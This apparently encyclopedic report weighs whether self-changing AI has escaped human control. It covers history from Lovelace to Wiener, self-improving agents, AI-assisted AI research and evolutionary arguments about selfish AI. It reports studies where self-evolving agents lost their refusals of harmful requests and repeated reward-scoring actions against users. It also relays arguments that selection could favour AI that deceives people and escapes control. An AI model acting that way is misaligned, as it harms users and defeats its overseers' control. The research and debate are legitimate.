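# Do AI Systems That Learn and Evolve on Their Own Have Agency That Humans Have Lost Control Over?

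## What the claim says and where it came from

The idea that artificial intelligence (AI) has escaped human control combines three claims: that AI systems now learn and evolve by themselves, that they are agents and no longer just tools, and that people have lost control of them as a result. Mathematicians and engineers argued over an early form of this idea in 1960. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave a related warning to a committee of MPs, saying that AI was advancing towards "systems that could build themselves without human control", as Woollacott reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026). Burnham used the usual name for this prospect, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which do the same in turn. Josh Self (2026), in *Burnham*, adds that the prime minister expected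 such systems to improve "in ways that we can't fully understand or guarantee we could control".

The warning drew on a letter from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Its leaders wrote that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They noted that AI companies already use AI to build their next models, and that there are signs this speeds up the work. Woollacott also cites the institute's finding that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete unaided had been doubling every eight months, and by February was doubling every five months or less. These findings concern capability and pace, and do not show that anyone has lost control. Burnham did not say that anyone had, and the demand that humans "must always retain control" implies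 that they have it now.

In the reported remarks, Burnham did not call AI an agent either, but the historian Yuval Noah Harari did at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he said that AI "can learn and change by itself and make decisions by itself". He compared AI to a knife that decides for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder, whereas the user of an ordinary knife makes that choice. The popular claim combines Harari's description of AI as an agent with Burnham's description of a machine that builds itself. It also changes "could" to "has", presenting a possibility as fact.

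### The parts of the claim

Taken apart, the claim contains five theses:

- The self-change thesis: AI systems are self-changing, meaning that their behaviour alters after their designers' last deliberate act, through changes that the systems make or that their operation causes. "Evolve" may mean no more than this, or it may mean selection among varying copies, as in biology.
- The agency thesis: the systems are agents, which pursue goals and choose actions of their own.
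- The prior-control thesis: people once controlled them.
- The loss thesis: people no longer do.
- The causal thesis: people lost control because the systems change themselves.

Evidence for one of these theses is often no evidence for another. An email filter that adjusts itself whenever users report spam is self-changing, but few people would credit it with goals of its own. A chess program with fixed rules pursues a win and selects its moves, but it does not change itself. A lorry whose brakes fail on a hill is out of its driver's control, though it neither learns nor has goals. The prior-control thesis is easy to miss because the word "lost" presupposes it. If developers could never direct a certain kind of system, they failed to gain control rather than lost it, and that problem has different remedies. The causal thesis can be false even if all the others are true, for instance if a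 company loses control of a learning system because it dismissed the staff who checked the system's work.

Some harms fall outside the claim. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that at the same hearing Burnham disclosed that attackers had used AI tools against Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, though the authorities did not yet know who was responsible. If people directed that attack, the AI was under human control, but by the wrong people. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) makes the same distinction between catastrophes in which an AI controls people and those in which a hostile state or criminals control the AI.

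Talk of lost agency is also ambiguous. It can mean that people have lost control of an AI system's agency, so that the system pursues its goals and nobody can redirect or stop it. Or it can mean that people have lost their own agency, the capacity to shape their lives and societies by their own choices, alone, together or through others. Suppose a trading program stops responding to its operators' commands for an afternoon and loses a great deal of money. The operators have no control over it during those hours, but the firm can scrap it the next morning and legislators can ban similar programs, so human agency is largely intact.

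Conversely, people could stop making most decisions without any AI disobeying them. Harari asked the Davos audience to imagine a human financial adviser and an AI one that had no life story or emotions but gave better advice, and to say which they would follow. A client who always follows the AI can still dismiss it at any moment. If that habit spread through banks, courts and ministries, people might decide very little even though every system did exactly as its owner asked. Burnham proposed several principles for an international agreement, including that AI should do what people want and that people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. That principle addresses control over AI systems, and the obedient adviser already meets it.

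### Models, training and agents

Most of the systems in this debate use a model, a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A language model computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, picks one, and repeats the process.

Weights are the numbers inside a model that largely determine how it responds. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), describes a small example, a game-playing program that scores each possible move on factors such as pieces gained and mobility, gives each factor a weight, and plays the move with the highest total. Modern models are neural networks, which consist of many simple arithmetic units connected together. The largest have many billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand.

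Training sets a model's weights. A training program compares the model's output with the output its developers want, slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this over enormous amounts of data. Developers usually keep the weights fixed afterwards, so an ordinary conversation with the model does not change them.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, a reward signal scores the attempt, and training adjusts the system's weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described a machine that worked on this principle. A reward would make the events just before it more likely to recur, and a punishment would make them less likely. He noted that this does not assume the machine has feelings.

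Engineers use "AI agent" to mean a model that works in a loop. It receives a task, takes an action such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result, and continues until it completes the task or stops without completing it. Engineers call such a system autonomous if it acts without human intervention, but that does not settle whether it is an agent in the philosophical sense.

The harness is the instructions, memory, tools and code around a model that turn it into a working agent. A model with the same weights can behave quite differently in two harnesses. An agent that saves notes to its memory and reads them a week later changes its own behaviour without changing its weights.

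### The dispute from Lovelace to Samuel

The best-known objection to machine originality dates from 1843, when the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints in full, she warned against "exaggerated ideas" of the engine's powers. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. The longer quotation in Libarynth's *the analytical engine* is less discouraging, because Lovelace went on to predict that putting formulae into a form the engine could use would show science in a new light.

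Lovelace thought the engine could do more than add. In an earlier note, in the text at Classics in the History of Psychology, she explains that it could handle quantities as if they were letters or other general symbols, and could switch from one process to another when a specified condition was met. But a person had to specify the condition. Her remark is about where the orders come from, and a machine can follow very elaborate orders even if all of them come from people.

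A century later, Turing responded to the version of it which holds that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines surprised him "with great frequency", since he seldom worked out carefully beforehand what they would do. He argued that people who think surprise impossible assume that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. The same paper describes a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to predict its answer to an untried number by studying its earlier replies. Nothing in his description suggests that the program learned or had aims, so unpredictability by itself is poor evidence for either.

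Turing's more serious answer was that machines could learn. He suggested writing a program that imitates a child's mind, which would be simpler than one that imitates an adult's, and then educating it. The teacher would use rewards and punishments, but because these carry little information, the teacher would also need to give orders in some symbolic language. Turing expected machines to observe the results of their own behaviour and modify their own programs to serve some purpose better, and he called this one of the "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams".

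Turing also saw a puzzle in the idea of a learning machine. A machine's rules of operation are supposed to describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it, so it seems they could never change. His solution was that the complete rules stay fixed, while learning rewrites lesser rules that have "only an ephemeral validity". He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because laws there change under a fixed procedure for making them. A machine of this kind does change itself, but by a method that someone else set. How much it matters that someone else set the method depends on how much the method leaves undecided.

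Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, extended the argument from originality to control. He rejected the saying that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. He objected even more to the reassurance people drew from it, that a man-made machine must always remain open to human interference. His example was a checkers program that stopped from time to time, searched the record of past games for the weighting of factors that best matched the wins, and played on with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their maker. This is a very demanding standard of control, since the beaten programmer could still switch the machine off, and Wiener himself granted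 that the list of factors it weighed might be rigid.

Wiener's argument about time is better. He allowed that people may be able to understand any machine they build, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task. To stop a machine, an operator needs to know when to stop it as well as have a switch. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who may have healthy muscles but cannot stand without information about the body's position. In the same way, people "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, unsaleable stock may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned to wage war from war games might win by the games' scoring but sacrifice the nation, if the rules did not match what the nation wanted.

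Wiener's bottle factory does not learn, and its only aim is the one its owner gave it. All the harm comes from information arriving too late. Wiener thus reached something like the loss thesis without the agency thesis, and in this example without self-change either.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the company's checkers program, replied in *Science* four months after Wiener's article appeared there. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives the core of the reply. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will", and that, barring occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that the machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. In his view, anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human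 will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Many people would accept that last option, and Turing had left it open, wondering whether anything of the mind would remain after all the parts that work mechanically were removed.

Samuel's and Wiener's views were mostly compatible, since Samuel denied the agency thesis and Wiener was worried about control. The bottle factory example fits both views, because every bottle carries out the owner's intention and the owner is still ruined. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" even support Wiener's argument, because a programmer can write the rule that derives them without foreseeing the results. The two men do disagree about whether anything comes out of a machine that nobody put in, but the answer depends on what "put in" means. Samuel may well have been right about his own program if it means that every move follows from the program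 and the games it has processed. If it means that the programmer knew the moves or could have found them, the program's victories over Samuel refute his claim.

Wiener came close to the agency thesis when he compared the intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave who ends up dominating a duller Roman master. He argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. The comparison assumes that the machine has a will, as a slave does, while the bottle factory example needs no such assumption. He had rejected the thesis more firmly eight years earlier. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes Wiener's 1952 view that the danger came not from "an independent will" but from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form.

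Samuel continued to disagree with Wiener. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in his 1981 comments he judged Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified", given how much good computers had done. That is a reasonable verdict on two decades of computing, but it does not address the argument that people may understand what a machine is doing too late, which would be stronger for faster machines.

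Retellings tend to merge the two positions. According to the September ABC News article, Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that humans would be unable to stop them. The main danger in Wiener's 1960 paper is that a machine will pursue the objective people gave it so quickly that they can't find out in time that it was the wrong one. Since then, people have come to specify less of what a machine learns. The checkers programmer chose the factors and let the machine adjust their weights, whereas training a modern neural network determines both, from more data than anyone could read.

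## How AI systems change themselves

People who say that an AI system changes on its own may mean anything from a chatbot adapting after a user corrects it to a company using AI to build its next model. These changes differ in who starts them, who decides how success is measured, and who can undo them.

### Four kinds of change

The most limited change happens within a single conversation. A language model computes its next words from all the text so far, so its later answers change if a user corrects it or pastes in examples of the format she wants. The user starts this change and judges whether the answers are better, although earlier training largely determines how the model responds to corrections. She can undo the change by opening a new conversation, because the model's weights stay the same.

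Changes to the harness can last longer because they are saved in files that the agent loads the next time it runs. An agent may save notes to its memory, rewrite its standing instructions, or write a small program and keep it as a tool. It may start the change itself, or the developers' code may make it review its work after every task. People usually supply the measure of success, such as a user's rating or a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), though some agents grade their own work. Anyone who controls the files can restore an earlier version. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes changes of this kind as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model.

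A system can also update its own weights as it works. Absolute Zero, a research method, comes close to this. A single model alternates between setting itself coding problems and solving them, and training on the results adjusts its weights. Researchers start the process and decide how to score the answers. Anyone who kept a copy of the old weights can reload it, but that discards everything the model has learned since. Removing a single bad lesson is much harder. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that as changes go deeper, from stored notes to control code to weights, each lesson can affect more decisions and becomes harder to trace or reverse.

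Finally, an AI system can help build the next model by writing training code, running experiments or producing training data. The existing model does not change, so this is self-change only if the old and new models count as the same system. The company starts the project, sets the targets and can decline to release the result. After release, it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that other people have downloaded.

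The main public models of late 2026 do not appear to update their weights while people use them. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, give two reasons why this would be difficult: retraining a language model after every session is prohibitively expensive, and training it on a few recent interactions erodes its general abilities. Zhou and colleagues reviewed coding products in August 2026 and found that the products tend to use stored notes and harnesses that people can inspect and edit. This evidence is indirect, because neither paper examines how each company runs its models.

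One possible exception is Grok 4.2, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In the blog *AGI Progress Journal*, akimakimov (2026) reports that xAI launched a test version in February with "rapid learning" and weekly improvement cycles. If that meant weekly retraining, the company was still changing the model, only more often. When a chatbot remembers a user from last month, the software around the model has probably saved notes.

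### What counts as self-evolving

Researchers use "self-evolving" more narrowly than this report uses "self-changing". Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, set three conditions, all of which a system must meet:

- Directed optimisation: some signal of success steers the changes towards better performance. Saving every conversation to a file does not qualify.
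- Cross-session persistence: the changes affect what the agent does in later sessions.
- Autonomous control: the agent decides when to change and what to change, and people do not approve each step, though they may set limits in advance.

ChatGPT, the authors' example of a static agent, meets none of these conditions. Agents that add everything to memory have persistence and autonomy but no direction. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that people tuned with human feedback, has direction and persistence but no autonomy. The examples that meet all three are research systems such as Reflexion, which stores written criticisms of its own attempts; Voyager, which builds a library of skills as computer code; and Gödel Agent, which rewrites its own program.

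The autonomy condition is less demanding than it sounds. Researchers often fix in advance when an agent will revise itself and which parts it may change, so the agent decides only what the changes are. If that is enough, an email filter that retrains itself on spam reports arguably qualifies too, since nobody approves each update. If the agent must also choose when to revise itself and which parts to change, some of the systems on the list may not qualify.

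### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 shows how much of such a loop the agent performs and how much people fix. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are out of reach in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. They started from one simple coding agent, which had a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files, and repeated the following steps:

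1. A control program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a coding task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The control program tests the new agent, first on ten tasks and then on more if it looks promising.
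5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the control program discards it.

An agent can join the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, because it may contain an idea that proves useful several generations later. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The additions included better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs and a step for reviewing proposed solutions.

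Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, and that version did worse. This suggests that the improved agents had become better at improving agents, which matters more for the self-change thesis than the scores do. The scores are also out of date. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reports that models have since come close to the maximum score on SWE-bench.

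The agents never altered the weights of the underlying models, the benchmarks, or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Turing's learning machine also had some fixed rules and some changeable ones. The researchers could also return to any version in the archive. Some other systems have fewer fixed parts. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), *Gödel Agent* and the newer *Hyperagents* let the system edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. But such a system still needs some measure of improvement, and somebody has to supply it or let the system set its own.

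### Learning and forgetting

The Darwin Gödel Machine worked on one benchmark at a time, but an agent in an office handles many kinds of tasks in succession. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether agents that rewrite their harness keep what they have learned when the work changes. They compared three methods, all using Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash with its weights fixed. ReasoningBank saves lessons from past tasks and retrieves the most similar one for each new task. GEPA rewrites a section of the agent's standing instructions. Meta-Harness can edit the instructions, the memory and skill files, and the control code, and it keeps an edit only if it raises accuracy on the current kind of task.

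Each agent worked through a sequence of 50-task blocks and learned after each task only whether it had succeeded. Nobody told it when the kind of task changed. Averaged over four such sequences, GEPA finished 3.7 percentage points above the unmodified agent, ReasoningBank 2.5 and Meta-Harness 1.4. In the sequence that moved between three databases, GEPA and Meta-Harness finished slightly worse than they started.

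In another sequence, the agent had to ask the user for missing details in the first block, while in the second the user supplied every detail and the scoring penalised unnecessary questions. GEPA raised success on the first kind of task from 53.8% to 69.3%, but success had fallen back to 56.3% by the end of the second block. Chen and colleagues conclude that current methods learn new tasks at the expense of stability, but their results are mixed. Meta-Harness, which can edit the most, kept all its gains on the first kind of task but ended two points below its starting level on the second. None of this resembles runaway improvement, though the experiment covers only changes to the harness.

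### Unintended drift

An AI agent that changes itself can also lose safeguards, which is more serious than forgetting a skill. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, introduced the word "misevolution" for self-change that departs from what was intended and has undesirable or harmful results. They had a coding agent running on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B model spend three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and summarising the strategies that worked. They asked it to write harmful code before and after these rounds. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

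Nobody had attacked the agent or trained it to be harmful. Its weights had not changed, so someone who noticed the problem could restore the original agent by deleting the stored strategies. But a before-and-after comparison can't show whether the content of the strategies weakened the refusals or whether any long block of coding advice would have done the same.

Shao and colleagues also found drift in weights. They tested models trained with Absolute Zero and similar methods, and every one scored worse on safety after training on data it had generated itself. When they ran Absolute Zero for 200 steps and measured safety every ten steps, the scores declined gradually, so no single step would have looked alarming. After training on tasks built around its own failures, an agent that operates a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

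In another experiment, the researchers gave seven leading models a record of past actions and the feedback they received, followed by a new request. The 40 cases came from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The researchers reported that models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated whatever had scored well before, against the interests of the user or the business, in more than 60% of cases. A customer service agent whose refunds had earned good ratings might offer refunds that nobody had requested. A medical agent whose record showed good feedback for reassurance told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. As in Wiener's bottle factory, the measure that people supplied is a poor substitute for what they want.

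Agents also created and reused tools with potential security holes in over 76% of cases, and failed to reject malicious tools from outside in nearly 93%.

The experiments show that drift can happen without an attacker, but not how often it happens in practice. The researchers wrote the 40 records by hand, although they saw similar results when they simulated whole interactions. They also used models from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Chen and colleagues' October 2026 experiment is newer evidence that self-change has unintended effects, but it measured skill, not safety.

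### AI that helps to build AI

Building new models is the form of self-change with the highest stakes, and Anthropic gives the most detailed account of it. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the number of lines, not their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had roughly quadrupled their output, though the company thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

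Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

Claude agents also worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly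 to full-sized models.

People at Anthropic still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. To test part of this judgement, the company picked 129 moments when a researcher had followed an unproductive line of work and could have chosen better, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

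Anthropic says that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. It says people still set the direction, but that their role is shrinking and human code review has already become a bottleneck. A reviewer who approves more code than she can read carefully is still formally in charge, but she knows less about what she is approving.

Anthropic has an interest in how people see its products, so outside evidence is valuable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, provides some in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues,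 2026) reports METR's guess that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration was due to AI. Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Anthropic's filing for its share sale is consistent with the finding. In a statement quoted by Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company says it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of the earlier pace, where AI could plausibly explain the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

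### How fast capabilities grow

METR also publishes the best-known measure of what AI agents can do, the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon is not how long an agent can work unattended. It also doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. A GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

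Anthropic reported in June that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling roughly every four months, down from every seven in an earlier period. Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of 12 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. In an update, METR added tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These figures compare successive models that companies trained, so they measure how quickly capabilities grow,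 not how much any system changes itself.

Progress is weaker on tasks where software can't check the answer. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction requires similar judgement, so these results fit Anthropic's description of what people there still do.

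The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between the people tested would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Multiplying a horizon by the same amount may not always represent the same progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

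Figures from inside the companies are also much lower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's own guidance suggests there would be some gap, because its tasks are tidier than most real work and its human times are those of newcomers to a project, who take longer than experienced employees.

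## Whether AI systems evolve by natural selection

In biology, natural selection changes the make-up of a population when some individuals leave more copies than others. This can happen without any individual changing, whereas learning changes an individual, such as a model whose weights adjust during training. People often say that AI evolves in the way that phones and cars do, meaning that this year's models are better than last year's. Products can improve in this sense without natural selection. For example, an engineer who calculates a better wing shape improves aircraft without selecting among copies.

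### The conditions for selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the process to three conditions. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, give them in roughly this form:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form or behaviour.
- Differing success: individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce.

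All three assume some kind of copying. None of them mentions genes or living things, requires variation to be random, or rules out a person doing the selecting.

Current AI systems meet some of these conditions more fully than others. Anyone who has a model's file can copy it exactly, though nearly always a person or a company decides to do so. Exact copying produces no variation, whereas errors in copying DNA produce some in plants and animals. People introduce most of the variation in AI on purpose, by training a copy further on their own data, merging the weights of two models or rewriting an agent's instructions.

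When someone trains an existing model further, the new model inherits a great deal because it starts from its parent's weights. Inheritance is looser between a company's successive flagship models, because developers may train a new one from scratch and borrow ideas from rivals. Some models are clearly more successful than others, as users adopt some in huge numbers and companies withdraw others.

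Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but point out that many products in a competitive market do too. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that populations can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit from a few parents, the variations are small and nobody directs the process. AI systems have complicated ancestry and often change in large steps, and their engineers can partly predict what a change will do. An agent that rewrites its own notes is not evolving in this sense, because it is not a population. The Darwin Gödel Machine does maintain a population, an archive whose members inherit a parent's code, vary, and are more likely to become parents themselves if they score well.

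### Evolution in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to meet all the conditions for natural selection. Its 20 agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent attempted the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the control program removed it, picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and had the model write a variation on that survivor's prompt for a new agent.

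In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they produced. An agent that used the initial average of 309 tokens would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth round.

Accuracy in the first market rose from 37% to 94%. In the second, which did not reward accuracy, token use fell by about half and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Agents that write out their working use more tokens and get more answers right, so selection against long answers also reduced the number of correct ones. Prompts late in the runs included lines such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of this market's ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder.

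The researchers also ran a version without payments, in which the program replaced two agents at random each round. Accuracy drifted upwards, though not by a statistically significant amount, so rewriting the prompts does not explain the collapse.

The agents had no information about the payment rules, no feedback and no memory. None of them was trying to survive or save money, yet the population came to look as if its members were. The researchers wrote the rules and their program did the copying, so the experiment is evidence of how selection can work on AI agents, not of AI systems evolving on their own. It also shows that selection can produce a trait nobody asked for, which matters for the dispute over how safe it is to breed AI.

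### From selection to selfishness

The dispute goes back to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. His two main premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, as competing companies and states copy whichever systems work best, and that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they pursue their own interests and spread with little regard for humans.

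Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its agent not to break the law and a less scrupulous one that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy it. Selfish agents can therefore spread without anyone designing them to be selfish, and a careful developer cannot prevent this by making its own agent safe. He adds that how far evolution goes depends on the number of generations, and that AI systems might pass through several in minutes.

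In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels developed the evolutionary argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They call an AI system evolvable if its "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions" can undergo Darwinian evolution, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish two ways this could happen. In the breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment where nobody sets the criteria, and it favors systems that are good at spreading.

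The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes Tierra, an artificial ecosystem that Tom Ray created more than 30 years ago. Small programs copied themselves and competed for a computer's memory and processing time. Parasites appeared that skipped the computationally demanding steps of copying and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. Their hosts evolved resistance, and then other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Ray had not specified any of these strategies.

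Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe, but do not think it is safe. Farmers have bred animals and plants for traits that do not help the organism escape, such as milk yield in cows or sugar content in beets. Developers breed AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that allows people to control other species. As HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises the point, selection for intelligence will make AI systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control. The claim that they will be more able is easier to defend, because a greater likelihood also requires some tendency to use the ability in that way.

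The three authors also argue that any incomplete attempt to stop AI systems from reproducing will favour those that can get round it, just as antibiotics kill most bacteria but leave the resistant ones to multiply. This argument is strongest once AI systems copy themselves without human approval, as bacteria do. A weaker form applies to AI under human control, since developers who discard every model they catch deceiving them will keep the honest models and any whose deception they missed.

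None of this requires high intelligence. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates the behaviour of mammals, which are far more intelligent. The paper therefore treats evolvability as a more important threshold than human-level AI. It also expects AI to evolve faster than organisms do, since a system could pass on what it has learned and borrow useful code from unrelated systems. It acknowledges that self-improving systems have so far stayed largely inside closed test environments, and that people still provide the maintenance AI needs. Its main recommendation is to keep AI reproduction under complete and centralised human control.

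### The domestication argument

Boudry and Friederich had already answered Hendrycks in 2025 by asking what kind of selection produces selfishness. Wild animals that secure food and avoid danger usually leave more offspring, so selection in the wild favours self-interest. Dog breeders often kill or refuse to breed from a dog that attacks people, so many breeds have become meek and obedient. Both processes meet Lewontin's conditions, the minimal definition of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses this definition to show that AI will evolve, but then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses what reproduces.

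One test of domestication is who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. By the same test, AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which to develop, copy, release and withdraw. A system would "go feral" if it began to copy itself without human supervision.

Domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. Boudry and Friederich note that an army could breed AI for lethality, as people have bred dogs to fight. They also consider whether competition might produce selfish AI that nobody intended, and they respond with the example of aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish accidents. They concede that AI has a wider range of uses than aircraft and that engineers understand less about how it works.

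This is a strong argument against the idea that evolution must produce selfishness, but it is less reassuring about breeding, because breeders sometimes get traits they did not select for. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous, and the agents in the token market became useless at arithmetic because they were selected for brevity. A customer would soon notice wrong sums, but might not notice a side effect that appeared only in unusual circumstances.

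### The exchange in PNAS

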